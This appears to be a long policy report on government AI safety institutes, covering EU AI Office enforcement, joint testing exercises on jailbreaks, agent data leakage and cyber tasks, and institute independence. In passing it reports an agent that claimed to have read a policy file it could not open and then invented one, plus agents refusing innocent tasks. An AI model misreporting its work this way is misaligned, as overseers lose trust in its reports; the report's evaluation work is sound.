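The usual reply is that the office can hire people with the skills it lacks. In 2025 the Commission put about €9 million of technical work on AI safety out to tender. The July rules also let it choose evaluators from a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a further selection. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is also on the panel, has been its lead scientific adviser on testing since August.

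This helps, but the office probably struggles, as UK AISI does, to compete with private employers. The Commission must also consider any contract an expert has had with a developer in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it will count against some of the most experienced candidates.

The objection is strongest against the office's own evaluations and much weaker against information requests, which need people who can read a company's test report and notice what is missing. Thirty-six people can do a fair amount of this work. Even Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and thinks its powers are sufficient, told Soares that the office needs more resources and technical expertise.

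### Is the Commission too political to do this?

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* includes the Act's definition, under which any reference to the office means the Commission. The institution that investigates and fines developers therefore also makes industrial policy for Europe.

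This could make enforcement too harsh or too soft. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, a month before the reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". The remark is understandable after that summer, but awkward for a body that may have to judge the same companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss the pace of development, so the Commission also wants their cooperation while it investigates them.

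Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the Commission has to give reasons, disclose its evidence, hear the company and defend its decisions before independent judges. There is also a case for leaving a decision as big as banning a model to people who answer to an elected parliament rather than to a team of engineers.

These safeguards work well against harsh enforcement, because a company that the Commission fines unfairly has a strong reason to sue. They do much less to prevent lenient enforcement. If the Commission drops a case because it fears a quarrel with a powerful company, that company won't complain, so somebody else has to notice. The scientific panel is best placed to do so, but Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to act on the panel's alerts or anybody to publish them, so the public might never learn that the panel had sent one.

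## How do institutes in other countries compare, and what do they test together?

None of the other national institutes began with powers like those of the EU AI Office. Most are much smaller than UK AISI, and several borrow staff from universities or older agencies. Since 2024 some of them have run joint tests, which have shown that two competent institutes can run what looks like the same test on the same model and get very different scores.

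### How each country set up its institute

| Country | Body and host | Powers over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | None; a 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate but has no penalties | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded electronics research institute | The AI Basic Act provides for the institute, but the science ministry holds the powers | Research, and tests of AI agents |
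| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | None | Tests across languages and of agents |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry department | None | Research in government laboratories and universities |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of existing state bodies | None of its own; the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for models | Evaluation methods and security |
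| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry department | None | Testing, and advice to regulators |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a group of universities and research bodies under the IT ministry | None | Research suited to Indian languages and conditions |
| Kenya | A government AI safety institute | None known | Tests in Kiswahili and of fraud |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research bodies | None; state regulators run the mandatory content tests | Research, and contact with foreign institutes |

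South Korea comes closest to the European model. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage their risks. The science ministry can demand documents and order a company to correct a breach. But the highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. That would deter a large company far less than the European fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. South Korea's institute is a research body that advises the ministry.

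Singapore is unusual because a university laboratory represents the state in international testing. The government funded the laboratory, the Digital Trust Centre, with S$50 million in 2022, before anybody was setting up AI safety institutes. Japan placed its institute in an agency that already worked on cyber-security. France formed its institute, INESIA, from existing bodies without creating a new legal one. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it, and the cyber-security agency, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory supply the expertise. This is a cheap way to start, but staff who stay with their existing employers may keep their old priorities.

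Canada's C$50 million covers five years, which is less per year than even the US center's $10 million. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, with A$29.9 million. The country had already been taking part in international tests, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

India and China both built their institutes as coalitions of existing research centres, but the resemblance is fairly superficial. India's ministry runs its institute directly, while the Chinese association mainly serves as a point of contact for foreign institutes. Its members, such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do their own research. Foreign governments have to go elsewhere to find out what Chinese regulators require of a model.

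Germany is the latest country to plan an institute. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against the country's banks. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host it. He thinks the location matters much less than the mandate, and in September the government still hadn't decided what would happen when the institute's researchers found a serious risk.

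### The network

At a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the institutes launched the network that governments had announced in Seoul. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The network has no authority over companies or its members.

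The network also dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the official explanation, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities that emphasizes developing testing methods. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

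The new name describes the work better, because the network had never set safety rules and its joint tests had been about method from the start. It is also easier to accept for an American government that dislikes the word "safety". The United States was still listed as a member in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and finished its first guidance on good practice.

That guidance for outside evaluators covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the question, make two evaluations comparable, and improve elicitation, as well as what to record so that others can find mistakes. Members also published essays on open problems, which AISI summarises. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details such as weapons questions. INESIA advised testers with little money to ask first which decision the result could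 change.

The network has published less testing lately. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint exercise up to October 2026 and found three, the last from July 2025. By this count, the network has spent more than a year writing about how to test without publishing a new joint exercise, a long gap given how fast models changed in 2026. It plans more guidance on testing agents.

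### The pilot: one model and three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same set of school maths problems to find out whether they would get the same result. They knew the problems were too easy to reveal anything about the model.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4% when tested in the United States, 94.8% in Britain and 89.9% in Singapore. The teams shared their code and read each other's logs. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much room the model had to reason before it answered. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after it corrected its set-up, so more than 60% of the errors it had first recorded came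 from the set-up rather than the model's arithmetic.

A reading test produced a wider gap, this time without anyone having made a mistake. The test included questions that the passage didn't answer, to see whether the model would invent something.

| Institute | How it prompted the model | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
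| Singapore | Basic instructions and four worked examples | 77.5 |
| Britain | Basic instructions and no examples | 73.3 |

The F1 score combines how much of the right answer the model gave with how much of what it gave was right. The American team had worked harder on its prompts, so its result is better evidence of what the model can do, while the British result may be closer to what a casual user would get. Both are reasonable things to measure. But if the two teams had tested different companies' models, a nine-point lead for the American team's model could have come entirely from the difference in prompts.

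### Ten languages

The next exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. The first results came out in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Japanese and Telugu. Each member then checked the answers in languages its staff could read, and Japan and Australia repeated the test in Japanese and Mandarin.

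People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. But for at least one of the models, only about half the answers to jailbreak attempts were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

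The exercise also compared an automatic grader with human graders. The two disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. The automatic grader's most common mistake was to approve answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Using it without human graders would have made the models look safer than they were.

Translation caused problems that graders couldn't fix. Canada's team handled Cantonese, and one prompt was supposed to test whether the models would help somebody violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so refusing would have misapplied Canadian law, but helping would have failed the test. The network had set out to measure whether safeguards still work when prompts are translated, and found that what counts as a harm can also change.

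### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, shifted from testing models' answers to testing their actions. Nine members took part, all except the United States. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyber-attacks.

In Singapore's part, agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a request to post the tweets in a file when one of them included a password. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one, far below the rates for the earlier question-and-answer test.

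The low scores reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behavior, so they don't mean that agents behave dangerously more than half the time. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out around 30% of the innocent tasks. Incompetence is likely to decrease as models improve, but dangerous behavior may not.

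The differences between languages are also uncertain. Each model did each task only once, and with 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, chance alone could move a score by about eight points either way. English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of the larger model. The automatic graders were worse than in the earlier exercise and disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. They did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

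In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks, normally ten times each. They then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The set of tasks | The largest effect by far: one model solved about 68% of one set and 11% of the other |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | One model's average score on the easier set fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; the other's hardly changed |
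| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no improvement |
| Removal of a tool | A small drop, because the models found simple ways round it |
| Instructions to reason step by step | No significant effect in the main analysis |

The finding on token limits was right for those models but soon went out of date, because either limit would have stopped a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy near its start. Guidance on testing methods needs an expiry date, or at least a rule for checking whether a model has stopped improving before it reaches the token limit.

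The testers also found faults in their own tasks. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. Based on a search of the logs, problems with the computer environment appear to have affected 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. A better model might have worked around many of these problems, but the scores probably understate what both models could do.

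Repeating the tests also mattered. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. A tester who ran the model only once could have mistaken a lucky success for ability, or an unlucky failure for inability, on more than half the tasks.

### Singapore and South Korea run the same test twice

The institutes of Singapore and South Korea, working without the rest of the network, tested whether an agent doing ordinary office work would leak private data when nobody was attacking it. They agreed on three models and 11 scenarios, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Each institute then built its own software environment and ran every scenario ten times per model.

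| | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model: runs both fully correct and fully safe | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| Best model: runs fully safe | 56.9% | 34.5% |
| Best model: correctness checks passed | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| Best model: safety checks passed | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| Weakest model: safety checks that never applied | 26% | 82% |

On the strictest measure, the same model scored almost five times as high in Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the difference to the set-up and the software around the agent. The number of individual checks the model passed differed much less.

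The gap grows because a run counts as perfect only if the agent passes every check. Suppose a run has ten checks and the agent passes each one independently with probability p. The chance of a perfect run is p^10, which is about 20% when p is 85% and about 4% when p is 73%. A 12-point advantage on each check therefore makes a perfect run more than four times as likely. Real checks aren't independent, so the actual figures differ, but the same thing happens with any score that counts only perfect runs over many steps. Readers can't learn much from a headline such as "only 8% of runs were safe and correct" without knowing the number of checks.

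The last row of the table shows another way safety scores can mislead. The weakest model was so bad at the tasks in South Korea's environment that it seldom got as far as handling sensitive data. It passed about 60% of the safety checks that did apply, roughly as many as the second-best model, because an agent that fails to send an email can't leak data in it. The two institutes were right to report how often tasks failed this way, and other testers should do the same.

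Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order on nearly every measure. This suggests that readers can trust a ranking that two separate set-ups agree on, but have reason to be wary of the absolute scores from either one. The tests also revealed failures that no score describes well. For example, one agent couldn't open the file containing its company's data policy, but reported that it had read it, then made up a policy and followed that.

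The final report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), expanded the test to 12 tasks and five kinds of leak. Again, none of the three agents was fully correct and safe across all the scenarios. The two institutes deliberately kept their different environments to see the same problem under different conditions. Testing in both environments costs about twice as much as a single test, but it is the only part of the joint work so far that could have exposed a gap this large between two complete agent set-ups.

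### A club of rich democracies?

Critics say that a few wealthy countries have appointed themselves to decide how the world tests AI. The network's membership partly supports this criticism. In July 2026 it had the same ten members as at its launch, and Kenya is the only one that isn't wealthy. India, the world's most populous country, isn't a member, and neither is China, which makes the strongest open-weight models.

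The half of the charge about "democracies" is the weaker one. Singapore, which the same party has governed since 1959, has led more of the joint work than any member except Britain. Singapore would be an odd choice if the network picked leaders for their democratic credentials. It leads because it did the work and built a testing platform early.

Adan and colleagues looked past membership to what each institute did in the three exercises.

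| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led at least one part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role in the tests grew over time. In the language test, its staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent test, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, covering risks that Kenyans face. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments, which were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a mandate for several years, but there is no public record of it having its own computing resources. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and argue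 that more money on the same terms wouldn't close it.

National income can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and didn't run a model in any exercise either. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to work on languages. The published reports show who ran the tests, but not whether the other institutes chose not to run them or were kept out. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

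Defenders of a small network reply that institutes need to trust one another to share methods. Their best example is the pilot, in which three institutes found an embarrassing error because they were willing to show one another their code and logs. People do this more readily with colleagues they know. Trust matters even more for tests involving weapons or cyber-attacks, where a leaked question could help an attacker. The US center seems very unlikely to give such tests to a Chinese counterpart.

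This is a good argument for keeping some tests within a small group, but it doesn't apply to most of the network's published exercises. They used public benchmarks and mainly open-weight models, and the network put the prompts from the language test online. Testing whether a chatbot gives out private addresses in Telugu didn't require a security clearance. The network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute, and those were two of the languages in which its automatic graders did worst. Indian testers would have been well placed to notice the graders' mistakes, though they might not have fixed them.

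The obvious remedy is to open the ordinary tests and keep the dangerous ones closed. Adan and colleagues would go further and give each existing member direct access to the models and at least one part of an exercise to lead and score. This need not be expensive. A Ugandan speech-recognition test, one of the African projects they studied, used about 20 hours of high-end computing. If more institutes ran the models, they would also produce more conflicting scores. Singapore and South Korea learned more from theirs than they would have from one institute's result, though a coordinator might find such conflicts a nuisance.

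## How independent are the institutes of governments and of AI companies?

No institute has much legal protection from the government that runs it, and only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to share a model. The UK AISI has still published many findings that companies might have preferred to keep private. But its independence rests mostly on custom, and a new minister or an angry company could end it.

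An institute may have to trade independence from ministers for independence from companies, or the reverse. An institute close to the prime minister can use his authority when it asks a company for a model, but may find it harder to publish something he dislikes. A university laboratory has less to fear from ministers, but companies can ignore it more easily.

Formal rules are also a poor guide to behaviour. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing its reports, though no public rule about them had changed. They could do this because no rule protected publication.

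### Seven tests

These questions cover most of the ways that somebody could put pressure on an institute:

1. Who appoints and removes the head? A director whom a minister can dismiss at will has a reason not to embarrass the minister.
2. Does a statute protect the body? Without one, a government can close or rename it in an afternoon.
3. Who sets the budget? A cut can punish an institute without anybody mentioning its findings.
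4. Who decides on publication?
5. Does access depend on the company being tested?
6. How does the institute handle conflicts of interest, such as a tester who used to work for the developer or hopes to?
7. Who reviews the work, and could they spot a mistake?

The ratings below cover only formal rules. "Strong" means a binding rule protects the institute, "partial" means a rule or a host organisation gives it some protection, and "weak" means it has no known protection.

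| Test | UK | US | EU | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Statute | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Budget | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unclear | Partial |
| Publication | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
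| Conflicts | Partial | Partial | Strong | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Review | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The ratings for the last four countries are the least certain. Araujo and colleagues couldn't establish Japan's funding in 2024 or what Singapore was spending after its initial grant.

Japan, South Korea and Singapore do slightly better on the first test because a minister who wanted a new director would have to go through an agency, a research institute or a university. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister jointly announced Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair, and no committee of MPs had to approve it.

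On the second test, the EU's AI Act protects the AI Office's work more than the office itself, because the Commission has a legal duty to enforce the Act but can reorganise the officials who do so. In Britain, ministers wanted the promised statute to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That could have made the institute harder to abolish without giving it any right to see their models.

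Canada gets a "partial" on budget because its government announced five years of funding at once, though a later government could still cut it. South Korea gets a "partial" on access because its science ministry has the power to demand documents. The EU does best on conflicts of interest because members of its scientific panel must be independent of developers and publish their interests. Britain and the United States mostly rely on general ethics rules for officials.

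Review is harder to rate because British MPs can question the UK institute's directors and European judges can overturn the Commission's decisions, but neither can rerun a cyber test. The best technical check so far was a test that Singapore and South Korea ran separately, and no rule required them to.

### What ministers have done with their control

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". In the same statement, published on the UK Parliament website, he said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and never had. But the institute's founding paper had listed biased outputs among its early priorities, so Kyle was at least narrowing its published remit, which he could do without anyone's permission.

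*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI against standards from political theory, and counts two changes to the British institute's mandate within 15 months. Rost thinks these changes removed broader social harms from the institute's scope. That seems a little too strong, because the institute kept studying how models persuade people and published the results in *Science*.

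The institute is also less free to publish than its long list of reports suggests. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute published the directors' letter of 29 November because Burnham asked it to. The letter supported a policy he was announcing that afternoon. A letter saying that the policy wouldn't work would be a much better test of whether the institute can publish what it likes.

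### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026, UK AISI came under pressure from a foreign government. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days.

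A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with what happened in June, when UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, unless the official meant only that American agencies go first.

Seventeen days is a long time in this work, more than four times as long as the institute's cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took. The episode also complicates the case for a British right of access. Such a right would help against a company that simply didn't want to cooperate, but here it would have made two American companies choose between a British legal order and a request from the White House. They might well have obeyed the White House, which had shown in June that it could take a model off the market.

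### Does dependence on access soften the findings?

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. UK AISI and the US center aren't regulators, so the worry is that capture could skew their findings. An institute needs access to models, and the few companies that have them can refuse. The argument is that its staff therefore want to stay on good terms with those companies, and may soften their wording, delay a result until after a launch or avoid an awkward subject, all without writing anything false. Ministers reading the reports would then conclude that the models are safer than they are and see less need for a law.

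There is very good evidence that institutes depend on companies. Developers refused access in 2024 and again in 2026, and in Britain they faced no penalty for refusing.

There is only circumstantial evidence that dependence makes the staff more sympathetic to the companies. UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so its staff work on shared projects with a company whose models they may also have to criticise. People also move between the institutes and the companies. Leung came to the UK institute from OpenAI, and its first research director, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, later joined Anthropic. A tester who hopes to do the same has a reason to avoid antagonising the company, but the company might also want to hire the tester who found the worst flaw in its models.

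There is even less evidence about companies' comments on drafts. It makes sense to show a developer a report before publication, because the developer can correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker. But the developer may also ask for kinder wording, and readers would never see the request. The closest public case is Anthropic's redaction of an outside evaluator's work, which Liam Byrne raised with Burnham. That evaluator was not a government institute, and there may have been sound security reasons for the redactions. Still, a tester who relies on a company's confidential material can end up with a report that the company has partly edited.

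UK AISI's published record mostly counts against the argument that it softens its findings. Its cheating study and its incident report both named the models that misbehaved, which a captured institute would probably have avoided doing.

Outsiders cannot tell how many reports an institute decided not to write. UK AISI's weakness is that it does not disclose when companies refuse to give it access to their models. It could fix this with little effort by publishing a register of which models it requested, which it received, how long it had each one, and whether it published the results.

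The last part of the argument is that cosy arrangements weaken support for regulation, a worry that Araujo and colleagues also recorded. An October 2025 exchange in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* is consistent with this. Asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd praised its research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. But the government may have had other reasons to avoid regulation, such as economic growth, and a year later the institute's own letter helped push the prime minister towards more oversight.

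The clearest case so far of an institute ceasing to publish is in the United States, where officials reportedly ordered a halt to reports. Present evidence suggests that politicians are a more serious threat to the institutes' published work than companies are, at least in the United States.

### Officials who join the companies

The best-documented conflicts of interest in Britain involve people around the institute rather than its testers. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In its *Advice letter* to him, the official committee that vetted former ministers' jobs saw a "reasonable concern" that the appointment might seem to offer unfair access and influence within government. He had confirmed that he wouldn't advise on specific UK policy matters.

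His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, took a job in external affairs at the same company. The committee's *Advice letter* on that appointment listed reasons to think the risk was limited: more than eleven months had passed since he left government, another party had taken office, and the technology department, rather than Downing Street, had been responsible for AI policy. The last reason is weaker here than it would be for most subjects, because AI safety policy has depended closely on Downing Street under three prime ministers.

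The sharpest dispute came in September 2026 and concerned a different public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research and doesn't test models for the government. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had earlier been the prime minister's AI adviser. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, and planned to stay at ARIA.

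Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September. Her reason was that ARIA spends public money on research that often involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

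The science minister's reply (McDonald, 2026) shows how officials handled one such case. They learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The public found out on 2 September. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, two days after Onwurah's letter, but agreed to remain until 6 November under stricter rules. Until then, ARIA could make no partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

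Officials had considered the conflict manageable for a month, and the arrangement ended four days after it became public. Treating this as evidence about UK AISI's staff would be unfair. But the institute works with many of the same companies, and the case suggests that publishing interests early may do more good than agreeing privately on recusal. McDonald has asked officials to look at stronger conflict rules for the whole department.

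### What closeness buys

The usual reply to these concerns is that an institute that kept its distance from AI companies would know much less. Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that Britain was working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Without early access, an institute would usually find flaws at the same time as criminals.

Close ties to AI companies help government institutes find skilled staff, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned at the companies. A rule against hiring from developers would exclude most of the best candidates. Institutes would do better to hire them and keep them off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two.

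This is a strong reply, but it justifies only the closeness that testing needs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want UK AISI to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check other companies' systems, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help firms become trusted providers and help set the requirements for government contracts, while a separate accreditation body would certify the firms. Separate certification is a sensible safeguard, but an institute with a stake in the success of British testing firms might still hesitate to announce that one of them had done bad work.

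### Two bodies built for independence

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can compel companies to produce evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommendations, but it isn't a regulator and can't ground an aircraft. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for fixed terms. No more than three can be from the same party.

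The board also works closely with industry. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers normally help investigate crashes of its planes, because they know the planes best, but the board's staff control the analysis. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company published information that investigators hadn't yet checked. The board could still demand evidence from Tesla after that, whereas UK AISI would risk losing access to a company's next model in a similar dispute.

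Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances. It depends heavily on government departments for data and analysis, much as an AI institute depends on developers, but a 2011 statute gives it a right to the information it needs. The Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs.

Neither design is foolproof. The law allows a president to dismiss a member of the transport board only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but President Trump removed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The government's borrowing costs then rose sharply. A 2024 law lets the office assess such plans without being asked.

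UK AISI would benefit most from copying the board's power to compel evidence, the MPs' veto over dismissals, and the OBR's right to report unasked. None of these would turn it into a regulator. The comparison is limited, though, because crash investigators examine something that has already happened, while an institute has a few days to judge what a model might do. Rost makes a similar point about nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges, whereas no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Even a fully independent institute could be wrong, so somebody would need to check its work.

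### The proposal for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the American scheme for testing models' cyber abilities, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

This slightly overstates the director's control. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that other officials also have a say in the standard. But the public can't see the threshold or the reasoning behind each decision. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

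Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from among the federally funded research centers, non-profit laboratories such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that work mainly for government. An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product before officials authorise it. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access.

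The proposal does well on independence from companies. In FedRAMP, the cloud provider normally pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please it. The research centers, by contrast, don't rely on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material, so the government could start fairly quickly.

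It does much less for independence from government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and is already a major customer of theirs. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed. But a laboratory that depends on defence contracts may be reluctant to tell the NSA director that he is wrong, and he could overrule it in secret. The scheme would be stronger if every such disagreement went automatically to the intelligence committees in Congress.

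Another remedy would be a sponsor outside the Defense Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the federation, calls for a research center for the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pools as industry. This would also address the salary problem, though the Commerce Department has its own interest in promoting American AI.

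Assessors would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a covered model, so a second team might have to work alongside the first rather than after it. They could examine only the models that developers chose to submit. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause argued more broadly that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Liu's plan would provide some of that independence but leave participation voluntary. Its most valuable part may be the published criteria for trusted partners, because they would cost little and let a rejected company check whether officials had followed their own rules.

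## What does it mean to base evaluation on democratic values?

"Evaluation based on democratic values" has at least four meanings. An institute could be independent of both ministers and companies and still never look at elections, discrimination or free speech. It could also choose all its tests in private. People who call for evaluation based on democratic values usually object to one of these things, but not always to the same one.

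| Meaning | What an institute would do | How it could still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for harm to democracy | Measure whether models mislead voters, treat groups unequally or suppress lawful opinions | Staff choose the tests alone and keep the results secret |
| Public participation | Let citizens help choose the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable | Citizens choose a test that measures nothing useful |
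| Accountability | Publish its findings and answer to parliament | It reports openly on weapons tests and never looks at elections |
| Cooperation among democracies | Share methods and results with institutes in other democratic states | The partners tell one another everything and their publics nothing |

An institute could in principle do all four. But progress on one does little for the others, so it matters which one somebody is asking for.

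### A test of election advice

Suppose that six weeks before a general election, UK AISI decides to test whether chatbots give voters correct information. Its staff write 500 questions about registration deadlines, postal votes and the photo ID that polling stations accept. They put the questions to several models in English and check the answers against the official rules. One model gets 4% wrong. The institute tells its developer privately, the developer corrects most of the errors, and the institute publishes the results three months after the election.

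This is a good test for harm to democracy because the questions have right answers and the corrections help voters. It doesn't show how many people would have believed the wrong answers. Finding that out takes experiments with human volunteers.

The same test does badly on accountability. People who used the chatbot during the campaign never learned that it was unreliable, and MPs couldn't ask about the test because they didn't know about it. The institute might have had a legitimate reason to wait, such as a fear of seeming to interfere in the election, but nobody outside it could judge that reason at the time.

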